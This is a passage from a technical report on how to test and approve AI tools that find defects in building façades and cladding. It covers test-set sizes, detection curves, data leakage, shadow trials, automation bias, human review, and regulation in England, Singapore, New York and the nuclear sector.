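Small tests can also fail good tools. A tool with a true sensitivity of 97% would find all 29 defects only 41% of the time. A test with 89 defects and four allowed misses is also enough to show at least 90% sensitivity, and the same tool would pass it 87% of the time. A supplier confident in its tool should therefore prefer the larger test.

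These numbers are valid only if the cases are independent, but buildings often come in near-identical groups. If a tool recognises the cladding on one block of an estate, it will probably recognise it on the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by *1 + (m − 1) × ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. Sixty unsafe blocks from ten estates of six, with a *ρ* of 0.5, count as about 17 independent ones. Finding all 60 would then show a sensitivity of at least about 84%, rather than 95%.

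Finding enough unsafe buildings is usually the expensive part of testing. If 2% of buildings have the defect, a tester would need to inspect about 2,950 randomly chosen buildings to find 59 cases on average, which would cost nearly £15 million at the £5,000 per inspection assumed earlier. A sample of that size would contain fewer than 59 cases nearly half the time, and the tester would need about 3,600 buildings to be 95% sure of finding that many. Finding 299 cases would take about 14,950 buildings on average, more than the roughly 12,000 residential buildings of 18 metres and over in England.

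### Test sets with extra defects

Testers can avoid most of this cost by seeking out buildings they already know are unsafe and adding a separate sample of sound ones. This enriched test set can give fair estimates of sensitivity and specificity, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. The predictive values need correcting because defects are much more common in the test set than in ordinary use.

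Suppose a test set contains 100 unsafe and 100 sound buildings, and the tool flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the sound ones. In the test, 90% of its flags are correct. To estimate the share for a population of 10,000 buildings, 3% of them unsafe, the tester weights each case by the number of buildings it represents. Each unsafe building represents three and each sound one 97, so the tool would flag 270 unsafe buildings and 970 sound ones, and only 22% of its flags would be correct.

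Because sound buildings are weighted so heavily, the result depends strongly on how precisely the false-alarm rate is measured. Ten false alarms among 100 sound buildings are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, so the share of flags that are correct in the field could be from 14% to 36%. With 1,000 sound buildings and 100 false alarms, that range would narrow to 19–25%. Sound buildings are much easier to find than unsafe ones, so there is little reason to test too few of them.

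Testers often also include sound buildings that are easy to mistake for defective ones, such as blocks whose harmless metal panels look like ACM. These lookalikes need their own weight if they are more common in the test than among real buildings. For example, lookalikes might be 10% of sound blocks but half of the sound test cases. If the tool flags 20 of 50 lookalikes and one of 50 other sound blocks, its raw false-alarm rate is 21%. Weighted by how common each kind is among real sound blocks, the rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%.

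To do this, the tester has to know how common lookalikes are. The same difficulty came up in blind trials described in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018). Teams of commercial inspectors used cameras to search prepared specimens for cracks, some of them near scratches and weld marks. NRC concluded that applying the results to real reactors would require data on how many such marks the parts have and how often inspectors raise false alarms in the field.

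Weighting cannot correct for a kind of defect that is missing from the test set. If all the unsafe buildings in the set come from lists of known cases, weighting cannot account for those that inspectors overlooked.

### Detection by crack size

Engineers who search metal parts for flaws without damaging them, a field called non-destructive testing, score detection by size with a probability-of-detection curve. A common form is

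*ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + k × ln(w)*

where *p* is the chance of finding a crack of width *w*, and *c* and *k* are numbers fitted to the hits and misses. For a hypothetical façade tool with *c* = 3.86, *k* = 2.4 and widths in millimetres:

| Crack width | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 16% |
| 0.2 mm | 50% |
| 0.3 mm | 73% |
| 0.5 mm | 90% |
| 1.0 mm | 98% |

This tool would score 98% on a test set of 1 mm cracks and 50% on a set of 0.2 mm cracks. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* that engineers use two sizes to summarise a curve of detection probability against crack size. The first, *a₉₀*, is the size at which the estimated chance of detection reaches 90%, which is 0.5 mm for this tool. The second, *a₉₀/₉₅*, is the upper 95% confidence limit on that size.

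The second figure is the basis of the 90/95 criterion, which requires 95% confidence that the chance of detection is at least 90% at the stated size. If the tester fitted the curve above to 100 cracks, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1 mm, the upper limit would be roughly 0.7 mm. With 400 cracks, it would be about 0.6 mm. If a building owner needs to find 0.5 mm cracks, the tool fails in both cases, even though its best estimate of *a₉₀* is exactly 0.5 mm. With 100 cracks, a tool would need a true *a₉₀* of a little under 0.4 mm to have a 50% chance of passing.

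To test whether a tool can detect cracks of a single size, a tester can use 29 cracks of that size and require the tool to find them all. NASA normally requires 29 flawed specimens for this test and has separate guidance for tests with fewer. According to the damage tolerance handbook published by AFGROW, a site for engineers who study crack growth, NASA uses the single-size method to qualify vendors. The US Air Force and many others prefer to estimate the whole curve of detection probability against crack size because it is more useful. However, AFGROW notes that the curve's confidence limits rely on approximations that require large samples.

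The choice of cracks matters as much as the number. Cracks that every tool finds or every tool misses provide little information about the limit of detection, so Xia and colleagues recommend concentrating on sizes near that limit. They simulated X-ray images of 105 cracks in a weld, and five inspectors each examined the images twice. Differences between cracks affected detection more than any other factor, including differences between inspectors. This is a reason to collect more cracks for testing an AI tool instead of more photographs of the same ones.

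Kompanets, Leonetti and colleagues (2023) described *Probability of detection curve for the automatic visual inspection of steel bridges* as a first attempt to produce such a curve for crack-finding software on steel bridges. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges Using Probability of Detection* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 239 photographs of cracks whose lengths inspectors had written on the steel. The detector missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. The table compares values from the 2026 study's fitted formulas with two curves for human inspectors, one from the trial by Campbell and colleagues and the other from guidance for offshore structures by DNV GL, a certification company.

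| Crack length | Software | Inspectors (Campbell and colleagues) | Inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 200 mm | 93% | 97% | 83% |

The software reaches 90% at about 117 mm. The 97% figure for inspectors at 200 mm is extrapolated beyond the longest crack in that trial.

Kompanets and colleagues conclude that the software can outperform inspectors on cracks shorter than 150 mm, but the comparison favours the software. Inspectors had already found every crack in the software's test, whereas Campbell and colleagues counted the cracks that their inspectors missed. Kompanets and colleagues also chose the software's threshold using its results on the test images.

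In 2023, Kompanets and colleagues warned that a network that processes the whole picture could learn to find the inspectors' marks instead of the cracks, so they used one that worked on small patches. The 2026 detector processes the whole picture, and its developers do not appear to have checked whether the marks helped it. Painting out the marks in a few dozen photographs and running the detector again would be an easy way to check.

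The strongest result is the effect of resolution. With resolution added by Kompanets and colleagues, the formula gives an *a₉₀* of about 20 mm at 17 pixels per millimetre of steel and about 370 mm at 1.5 pixels per millimetre. At 1.8 mm per pixel, the earlier estimate for a wide-angle drone camera five metres from a wall, it predicts only an even chance of detecting a 100 mm crack. Concrete façades may differ, but a curve measured on close-up photographs cannot support a claim about drone surveys.

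Crack length may also be the wrong measure for a camera. In the NRC trials, the width of a crack's opening affected detection far more than its length did. A long, tight crack can therefore be harder to see than a short, open one, and a detection curve based on length would not show this.

Crack width has to be measured accurately and in millimetres. *FDAM* (2026), a study of road cracks, gives separate results for thin and thick cracks, but it groups them by width in pixels, which depends on the camera and its distance from the crack. *Reliability of crack detection for baseline condition assessments* (Laefer, Gannon and Deely, 2010) compared methods on four buildings in Dublin and found that photographs and laser scans tended to overstate crack widths by at least 5 mm. Cameras have improved since, but testers should still measure the cracks by hand.

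Laefer and colleagues also roughly show how many cracks each method misses on an ordinary building. On a four-storey brick block, two inspectors using four methods recorded 95 cracks between them. Each found 13% of these from the street. The best result from photographs was 46%, compared with 31% from a boom lift. These are not true detection rates, because the 95 may include false alarms and leave out cracks that neither inspector saw.

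*Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* limits probability of detection curves to flaws whose size affects detection and which the tester can measure accurately. A combustible panel core has no useful size in this sense, so the tester has to count finds and misses for each type of panel instead.

### Defects the tool has never seen

After the Grenfell Tower fire, officials at first searched for aluminium composite material (ACM) cladding. By June 2020, the housing ministry had promised another £1 billion for high-rise buildings with other types of cladding that had since proved unsafe, according to the National Audit Office. In August 2024, the ACM programme covered 503 of the 4,771 buildings the ministry was monitoring. Even if a tool had passed a perfect test on ACM in 2018, that test would have provided no evidence of how well the tool worked on most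 of the other buildings.

Even a large random test can miss a rare type of unsafe wall. Suppose one type accounts for 1% of unsafe walls, and a tool always misses it but finds every other kind. A random sample of 59 unsafe walls has a 55% chance of containing none of that type, in which case the tool would pass. That result would be correct for overall sensitivity, which is 99%, but people living behind that type of wall would still be at risk.

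Showing with 95% confidence that a tool has at least 90% sensitivity for each of ten defect types takes 290 defects, 29 of each type, with no misses. DefectBench, the façade test described earlier, probably had about seven rust stains in its test images. Finding all seven would show, at the same confidence, only that a model's sensitivity for rust was at least 65%.

Some software is designed to flag anything unfamiliar. Developers train it only on defect-free items, so they don't need examples of defects. One common design turns each small patch of a photograph into a list of numbers and stores the lists from the defect-free items. It then scores each patch of a new photograph by the distance between its list and the nearest stored list, and a large distance counts as a possible defect.

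Most tests of this approach use factory goods, and the results are mixed. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that two well-known existing methods averaged 59% and 54% on a score for locating defects, where 100% is perfect, across a difficult set of eight kinds of product and material. They fell below 30% on the hardest kinds. Another method's score dropped by 51% under mixed lighting. Outdoor walls vary far more than products on a factory line, and a mural or a new colour of render would be unfamiliar but not defective.

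Researchers can test whether a trained detector finds unfamiliar defects by leaving one type out of its training and then testing it on that type. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) did this with simulated faults in data from a particle physics experiment. The trained detector found 17% of the faults of the omitted types, whereas a simple scan for unusual values found 25%. Combining the two methods caught nearly all the strong examples of some types, but only 23% of the faults overall. The omitted faults also had similar underlying causes to the others, so a new kind of fault could be even harder to detect.

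Particle data are very different from cladding data, but the same method applies. A supplier could retrain a façade tool several times, leaving out one defect type each time, such as loose panels or spalling, and publish the detection rate for each omitted type. A buyer who can't retrain the tool can ask which defects it was trained on and test it on others. If the tool can flag cases as unfamiliar, the buyer should record how many new defects it flags and how many sound walls it sends for inspection, since flagging every unusual building would not save any work.

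All of these tests cover only defects that someone has thought of. To avoid verification bias, engineers also open a random sample of the walls that the tool cleared, and these walls offer the best chance of discovering a type of defect that nobody anticipated.

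## Testing on new buildings and with working inspectors

A tool can meet its pass mark on a careful test set and still perform poorly on the next estate, where the concrete, weather and camera are different and the surveyor is in a hurry. To close this gap, testers can first try the tool on buildings that were not used to develop it, then run it during live surveys without showing inspectors the results, and finally compare inspectors who have the tool with inspectors who do not.

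### Splitting by building, not by photograph

If developers divide their photographs at random into a training set and a test set, the same wall can end up in both. A drone takes overlapping pictures as it passes a façade, so one crack might appear in five of them. If each photograph has an 80% chance of going into the training set and one of the five goes into the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The model can then score well by recognising a wall it was trained on, an error called data leakage.

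In *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023) examined a popular set of satellite images for training software to outline buildings. About 56,000 of the 60,000 validation images, or 93%, were also in the training set. The paper's 2026 supplement reports that one published model had an average precision of 79.7% on test images with exact copies in the training set and 65.4% on the rest. Its average precision on the whole test set, the figure usually reported, was 79.4%, which barely reflected the drop.

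Adimoolam and colleagues found the copies by shrinking each image, reducing it to a 64-bit fingerprint of its broad light and dark patterns, and looking for matching fingerprints. This catches exact, rotated and flipped copies, but it would probably not match two photographs of the same balcony taken a metre apart. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones. It is safer to group photographs by building before splitting them, so that every picture of a building, whatever its date or angle, goes into the same set. Identical blocks on an estate should stay together too.

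Some datasets only partly separate the structures used for training from those used for testing. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) describes 2,895 drone photographs of seven bridges, with overlapping views of the same span kept in one set. This prevents near-duplicates from appearing in both training and test sets, but two spans of one bridge may still end up in different sets, and they are likely to have the same concrete, builder and weathering.

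Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of data split affects model scores on drone photographs of power lines. They trained ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on several splits. They scored each model by the average share of items it classified correctly across six classes, one of which is "good".

| Test items | ResNet-50 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
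| New crops, same towers | 95% | 94% |
| New photographs, same towers | 97% | 92% |
| Nine unseen towers, first run | 68% | 76% |
| 14 unseen towers, average of three runs | 95% | 91% |

Zhang and colleagues had already corrected the first two rows after discovering that their original models had trained on about 70% of the new test items. Qwen's lead in those rows disappeared once they retrained both models.

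The two tests on unseen towers gave very different results, partly because ResNet-50 missed every example of a rare defect type in the nine-tower test. Without that type, its score still fell from 96% on familiar towers to 82% on unseen ones. In the other test, it did as well on 14 unseen towers as on familiar ones, so a result from a handful of structures depends heavily on which ones the tester chose. Yang and colleagues saw similar variation on façades, where one detector, CMA-Det, had a mean average precision of 0.18 on one held-out inspection project and 0.36 on another. Testers should therefore repeat the split until every building has been in the test set, and publish the spread as well as the average.

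Grouping does not always lower the score. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), keeping all the patches from a satellite scene together reduced the score by an average of 0.017, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap varied by more than twice that between five runs, and in one run grouping raised the score. But a tester can't know in advance whether leakage will matter, and grouping needs only a building reference on each photograph.

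A model can also score well on test buildings because they are close to the buildings it was trained on. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (2026) compared predicting a building's number of floors from its photograph with predicting it from its location alone. Both methods did worse when the test buildings came from separate areas than when they were chosen at random, but the location method lost more, and the photograph method's advantage grew from about 12 to 21 percentage points. The random split had therefore made the photographs look less useful than they were. It could also make a cladding classifier look better than it is if the classifier has mostly learned which neighbourhoods have cladding.

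### Holding out cities, eras and cameras

Testing on new buildings in a familiar city is still fairly easy, and a harder test uses a different dataset, with its own places, cameras and labels. *CrackSegFlow* (2026) trained a crack model on each of five public datasets in turn, four of road surfaces and one of concrete structures. The average F1 was 63% when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images and 42% when they came from one of the other four. F1 for individual pairings of datasets ranged from 18.5% to 64%.

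The true drop could be smaller or larger than 21 points. Two of the datasets mark every crack as a line one pixel wide, while others mark its full width, so a model could find the right crack and still score lower. On the other hand, the team cut 500 tiles from as few as 167 photographs and does not describe keeping tiles from the same photograph together, so leakage may have raised the 63% score.

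The team also adapted the models by measuring the shapes of the cracks in 10% of the new dataset's training labels, generating synthetic images with similar cracks, and training on those. The average F1 on unfamiliar datasets rose from 42% to 57%. A supplier could do something similar with a small labelled sample from a landlord's own blocks, but the test would then have to exclude those blocks.

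Unfamiliar architecture also causes large drops in performance. *UnderOneFacade* (2026), a test of software that labels the parts of a façade in 3D scans, reports that several models lost more than 30 F1 points between European and Asian scenes. Radiometric data, which record the appearance of surfaces rather than their shape, helped little and sometimes worsened the results. The researchers took this as a sign that the models relied on quirks of appearance in their own dataset.

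In *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes*, Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa (2026) tested how well BMAT identifies wall materials. BMAT is the street-view model whose labels had matched outside map records less often than its own test set suggested. It scored an F1 of 88% on photographs from London, a city in its training data, and 64% on photographs from Gainesville, Florida. The best general model, with no special training for the task, scored 93% in London and 77% in Florida. Since that model also lost 16 points, the Florida test was probably harder in general, and perhaps only the other eight points of BMAT's drop came from unfamiliarity. Running a general model on the same photographs is a simple way to estimate how much of a drop comes from a harder test.

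Including a city in the training data did not ensure good results there either. BMAT, developed with pictures from Google and Baidu, scored 67% on photographs from the crowd-sourced service Mapillary, although its training data covered several of the same cities.

A gap in time between photographs and records can distort these tests. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa checked the dates of their Florida photographs against building permits. Only 74 of 154 roof-material records passed for the Mapillary pictures, and most of the others failed because the owner had taken out a permit for a new roof after the photograph was taken. For the Google pictures, 139 passed. A tester in England who compared a 2019 street photograph with a 2025 external wall appraisal could mark a tool wrong for correctly identifying panels that the owner removed before the appraisal.

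A developer testing a tool for English blocks might leave out every building in Leeds, retrain the tool and test it on Leeds. They could then do the same with every block finished after 2010, since builders' products and details change over time and the housing ministry's storey counter did worst on modern buildings. They could also leave out every picture from one model of drone, because most concrete-defect datasets come from a few bridges, with fixed equipment and particular camera positions, as *dacl1k* (Flotzinger, Rösch and colleagues, 2023) points out. It is best to leave out one factor at a time. In the Florida study the region, image source and labels all changed together, so Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa could not say which caused a drop.

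A buyer who can't have the tool retrained can ask which places, periods and cameras its training data covers, then test it on buildings from other places, buildings from other periods and images from other cameras. If the worst of these results comes from buildings like the buyer's own, it is a better guide than the average.

### The shadow trial

External validation still uses photographs that someone has selected. In a shadow trial, inspectors survey buildings as usual and sign their findings, and the tool then processes the same buildings without anyone on the job seeing its output. The tester fixes the tool's version and threshold beforehand and logs the inspector's and the tool's answers for every balcony or door.

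The inspector is not the truth here, so the tester needs independent checks, made close up and with measurements. The checker should work from a mixed list that doesn't show who flagged what. Suppose a trial covers 1,000 balconies. An engineer checks every disagreement and a random sample of the cases where the inspector and the tool agreed:

| Result | Balconies | Checked | Defects confirmed | Estimated defects |
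|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 40 | 20 | 19 | 38 |
| Only the tool flagged | 60 | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the inspector flagged | 20 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Neither flagged | 880 | 110 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 46 | 72 |

The tool found about 50 defects and the inspector about 52. Only defects that one found and the other missed affect this comparison, because those that both found or both missed count equally for each. Measuring how good either one is also requires checking balconies that neither flagged. Without those checks, the total would be 64 defects and the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 78%. Checks on 110 of the 880 such balconies turned up one defect, which suggests about 8 in all and lowers the estimated sensitivity to 69%. That estimate is uncertain, because one defect in 110 checks is consistent with anything from almost none to about 44 among the 880.

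A shadow trial also shows how often the tool lacks a usable photograph. Trees, scaffolding, washing, wet concrete and low sun spoil photographs, and developers usually remove these from their test sets. The tester should count every balcony on the building, including those with no photograph, and record whether the picture was missing, too poor to use, or rejected by the tool. If 15% of balconies have no usable photograph and the tool finds 90% of the defects on the rest, it finds about 77% of all defects, assuming defects are equally common in both groups. The trial should run through both winter and summer, because the share of balconies without a usable photograph is probably higher in November than in dry June weather.

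Sometimes the tool will flag a dangerous defect that the inspector missed, such as a loose panel above a pavement, and keeping that secret for the sake of the trial would be indefensible. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the AI result. If the software's risk score was above a preset level, the case went to the radiologists' consensus meeting even when neither had flagged it. This worked better than the conventional method. In a building trial, a second engineer could similarly check the tool's most serious flags on the day the inspector signs. The tool would then affect some repairs, but the inspector's original findings would still be a fair record of what people find without it.

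### Inspectors with and without the tool

A shadow trial can't show what inspectors will do once they see the tool's answers. Measuring that takes an experiment that compares the same people's work with and without the tool. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which came first.

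A surveyor would probably still remember a bulging wall after four weeks, so a building trial could use two matched groups of blocks instead of sending inspectors back to the same ones. Half the inspectors would use the tool on the first group and inspect the second without it, and the other half would do the reverse. The tester would measure defects found, false alarms and time, and analyse the defects the tool missed separately from those it flagged. If inspectors find fewer of the missed defects with the tool than without it, the tool is making them less careful.

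Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output over contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The report describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when they had a favourable view of AI or when correcting it took extra effort. For a building inspector, that effort could mean going back up in a lifting platform to check a "no visible defect" result.

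Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. The lung study supports this. Pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 observations, but in 81 of these the same person had also been wrong without it. In the other 12, about 0.2% of all observations, a correct diagnosis became a wrong one. Without the unassisted readings, all 93 might have looked like deference to the AI.

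It isn't clear which group building inspectors would resemble. An engineer working out why a slab has cracked is in a similar position to the pathologists, but someone clicking through 3,000 drone photographs in an office may be more like the online workers.

Few experiments have used inspection tasks. In *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard had 28 people look for targets around a simulated bridge from a drone's viewpoint, with imperfect visual cues on some trials. The presence of cues made a significant difference, but their style did not. In a factory study, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers judged 200 images of electronic products. Some saw only the AI's quality score, and others also saw a heat map explaining it. The AI was equally accurate in both groups,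 but the workers with heat maps did better. A crack detection tool should therefore mark where it detects a crack, and it should be tested with the display inspectors will use, since a different display could change the result.

### When defects are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a laboratory experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. This seems to happen partly because people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

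This can reverse the result of a comparison between inspectors and a tool. Suppose a tool finds 85% of defects however common they are, and inspectors perform like the people in that experiment. The inspectors would find more defects than the tool (93%) in a trial where half the items are defective, but fewer (70%) in a survey where 1% are defective. The bridge trial by Campbell and colleagues was much closer to the first situation.

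A fair comparison needs defects to be about as rare as they are in normal work. One way to do this is to slip photographs of known defects into several weeks of ordinary surveys without telling inspectors which ones they are. This is slow, so some testers will have to use a test set with extra defects. They should then publish the share of defects in it and avoid presenting the inspectors' score as their performance in the field.

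Planted items might also keep inspectors alert, but the evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, and the 2026 study of probe trials describes the effect as stubborn. Planting known defects is still a good way to measure misses, even if it does little to prevent them.

### Following up what was cleared

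The Swedish MASAI trial, which Gommers and colleagues reported, is a good precedent for checking what people and AI miss together. The software scored each breast X-ray from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

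The researchers checked safety on the first 80,033 women, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that they presented the result only as evidence that detection had not declined. They then followed up the women whom screening had cleared to measure missed cancers, as described in the earlier example of a non-inferiority margin. The follow-up suggested that the lighter reading of low-scoring X-rays had not led to more missed cancers, which a count of detected cancers alone could not have shown.

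Missed defects in buildings are harder to detect later than missed cancers, which usually cause symptoms eventually and are then recorded by a hospital. A missing cavity barrier may cause no problems until there is a fire, so a building trial would have to look for misses deliberately. It could randomly assign estates to inspection with or without the tool, open a random sample of cleared walls in both groups, and require contractors to report any defects they uncover during later work. For cracks and loose concrete, a different inspector could repeat the survey a year later without seeing the first report.

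Relying on past findings instead can be misleading. The study of different software versions used Norwegian screening records. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers that had appeared between screenings, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. Similarly, a façade tool tested only on defects from old survey reports could get better at finding the kinds of defects surveyors already catch without getting better at finding those they miss.

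MASAI is also a limited precedent because at least one radiologist read every X-ray. It supports using software to decide how much human attention each case gets, but it provides no evidence for letting a tool clear a building that nobody inspects.

### "A human reviews every result"

Suppliers and regulators often offer human review as the safeguard against a tool's mistakes. Whether it works depends on two numbers. If the tool's sensitivity is *Se*, the reviewer keeps a share *k* of its correct flags and catches a share *c* of the defects it missed, then together they find

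*Se × k + (1 − Se) × c*

Suppose the tool finds 90% of defects and the reviewer mistakenly dismisses 5% of its correct flags. If the reviewer catches none of the defects the tool missed, together they find 85.5%, less than the tool alone. The reviewer has to catch 45% of the missed defects to match the tool alone. If the reviewer catches 70%, the rate in the laboratory experiment when targets were rare, together they would find 92.5%.

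Catching 70% would be difficult in practice, because the tool leaves the reviewer with very few defects to find. If the 10,000 buildings in the earlier example, 3% of them unsafe, were photographs instead, the tool would clear 8,760, and only 30 of those would contain a defect. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 24 hours, and the reviewer would be looking at photographs the tool had already marked as clear. If the reviewer checks only the flagged photographs, as the housing ministry's staff did with its image tool, *c* is zero.

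*Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* argues that four decades of research show that human oversight fails wherever rules require it without working out how much is needed. In the example above, working this out would mean setting the hours, the number of photographs per shift and the share of misses the reviewer must catch, before anyone relies on the review.

Review is more reliable for removing false alarms. In the same example, if the reviewer dismisses 80% of the 970 false alarms and 5% of the 270 correct flags, 57% of the remaining flags are correct, up from 22%, but about 14 more defects are missed.

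Review is also much stronger when the reviewer has evidence that the tool lacks than when they only look again at the photograph the tool analyzed. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* describes a Japanese system in which the software only displays possible cracks, and inspectors remain responsible for examining the bridge deck closely themselves.

A supplier who relies on human review should therefore be able to show *k* and *c*, measured on known defects that the reviewers did not know were tests. The defects should be about as rare as in real surveys, and the reviewers should have their usual workload and time limits. The supplier should also compare the reviewer using the tool against the tool alone and an inspector working alone. Once the tool is in use, it is worth tracking how often reviewers overrule it. If that rate falls towards zero while independent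 checks still find the same number of errors, the reviewers have probably stopped checking the tool's output.

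## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

England appears to have no official test that an AI inspection tool must pass before anyone relies on it. Neither the Building Safety Regulator nor the housing ministry seems to have published one, and the single construction regulator that might set one does not exist yet.

The Building Safety Regulator (2026) is interested in technology mainly for its own work. In its plan for the year to March 2027, it is looking for tasks that automation could speed up. It is also considering how new technology could save time on site inspections, because the country is short of registered building inspectors. The plan's section on professional standards is about the competence of people, according to Designing Buildings' summary, *Building Safety Regulator strategic plan 2026 to 2027*. HSE is preparing guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, but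 it mostly regulates workplaces and the machinery in them.

The proposed single construction regulator would combine functions now spread across many professional, product and building-safety regimes (Benn, Metcalfe and Jinadu, *The single construction regulator*, 2026). A cladding classifier is partly a product and partly a step in a professional's judgement, so it is unclear who would approve one under the present split. The government consulted on the regulator until 20 March 2026 and promised a full response that summer (Hawkins and Roach, *Latest developments under the Building Safety Act 2022*, 2026). For now, whoever buys the tool or signs the report has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

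### Singapore and New York

Singapore comes closest to approving AI tools for façades. *Periodic Facade Inspection (PFI)*, from the country's Building and Construction Authority (BCA), requires most buildings over 20 years old to have a façade inspection every seven years by a qualified professional called the competent person. Since May 2025, competent persons have been able to do the visual part by drone without individual approval, provided they notify BCA and an accredited company flies the drone (BCA, *Use of Accredited Drone Service Providers for Periodic Façade Inspections*, 2025). Other drone companies still need written approval.

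Under the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Specific Requirements for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies in Building Façade Inspection* (2023), an accredited company must have AI software that detects defects and masks people and vehicles in the pictures. A team that includes an AI assessor checks the software's performance before the council accredits the company, in the second year, and at renewal in the fourth. The company must keep the software's output files and record where each defect is on the building. It must also list any pictures the software can't use and inspect them separately.

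The council's sample certificate lists the software version and the types of defect it covers, such as cracks, spalling and corrosion. It also lists a "no defect scenario", which suggests that assessors check how the software handles walls without defects. DefectBench, the façade test described earlier, did not include this check.

Someone the council has assessed must sign the accredited company's report. The competent person is still responsible for the inspection, must attend the flight or send a supervised inspector, and must personally review every photograph. The software is therefore a second check, and no wall can pass on its results alone. Competent persons spend less time on ropes and platforms, but no less time reviewing photographs.

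The Singapore system has some weak points. A resident would have to buy Singapore Standards' specification, *Building facade inspection using unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)* (2021), to learn the minimum benchmarks for the AI. The accreditation council's technical note has no rule on retesting a new version of the AI that comes out between scheduled checks.

BCA also asks competent persons for original photographs of defects, at 1.5 mm per pixel or finer. That limit is about 19 times as coarse as the 0.08 mm that Rostami and colleagues recommended for measuring cracks. Photographs at the limit could show spalled concrete but not hairline cracks. BCA could build a valuable test collection from these photographs if it also gathered photographs of walls that competent persons had found sound.

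In New York City, approval depends on a person rather than a tool. Owners of buildings taller than six storeys must periodically hire an experienced engineer or architect to inspect the façade and file a signed report with the Department of Buildings. A city report required by a 2020 local law described drones as useful for collecting photographs, videos and thermal images, particularly on larger buildings. The city does not appear to test or accredit software that looks for defects in those images.

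An engineer who uses AI inspection software in New York has to judge it alone. This arrangement is simple, and it puts the responsibility on someone who could lose a licence. But every engineer would have to repeat the same test, and few have access to enough known defects to do it properly.

### How the nuclear industry qualifies an inspection method

Europe's nuclear operators have had a formal system for making this decision since the 1990s. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) wrote it for ultrasonic scans and similar methods for finding cracks in pipes and pressure vessels. The current edition is the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), and ENIQ considers its principles equally suitable for components outside the nuclear industry.

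The plant operator begins by stating which component needs inspecting, which defects matter, how large they are and what detection rate is needed. The operator or its inspection company then submits a written procedure and a technical justification, which gathers all the evidence that the procedure works. A panel of experts, called the qualification body, assesses both documents, decides whether trials on test pieces with deliberate defects are needed, and issues the certificate. Where the law requires qualification, the regulator uses the certificate as evidence and makes its own decision about whether to give permission.

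ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) applies this method to AI. It considers four uses, from a model that rechecks a human analyst's finished work to one that analyses the data alone. ENIQ concludes that all four need qualification, including the recheck, which may influence the analyst even if it is meant to be independent.

The developer must freeze the model before the trial so that it stops learning, and the trial must be blind. The qualification data must be independent of the development data. ENIQ suggests that the hardest test cases could include flaw types that were scarce in the training data. The panel may also add flaws smaller than the required size to see how much margin the model has.

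Some of ENIQ's rules would exclude common claims about building tools. ENIQ considers qualification impossible when nobody can specify the types and positions of defects in advance, so a tool sold to find "any façade defect" could not qualify. It also excludes procedures that don't fully describe every decision step, because the result would depend too much on the expert. Software that identifies a panel's material might therefore qualify, but the final judgement under PAS 9980 could not.

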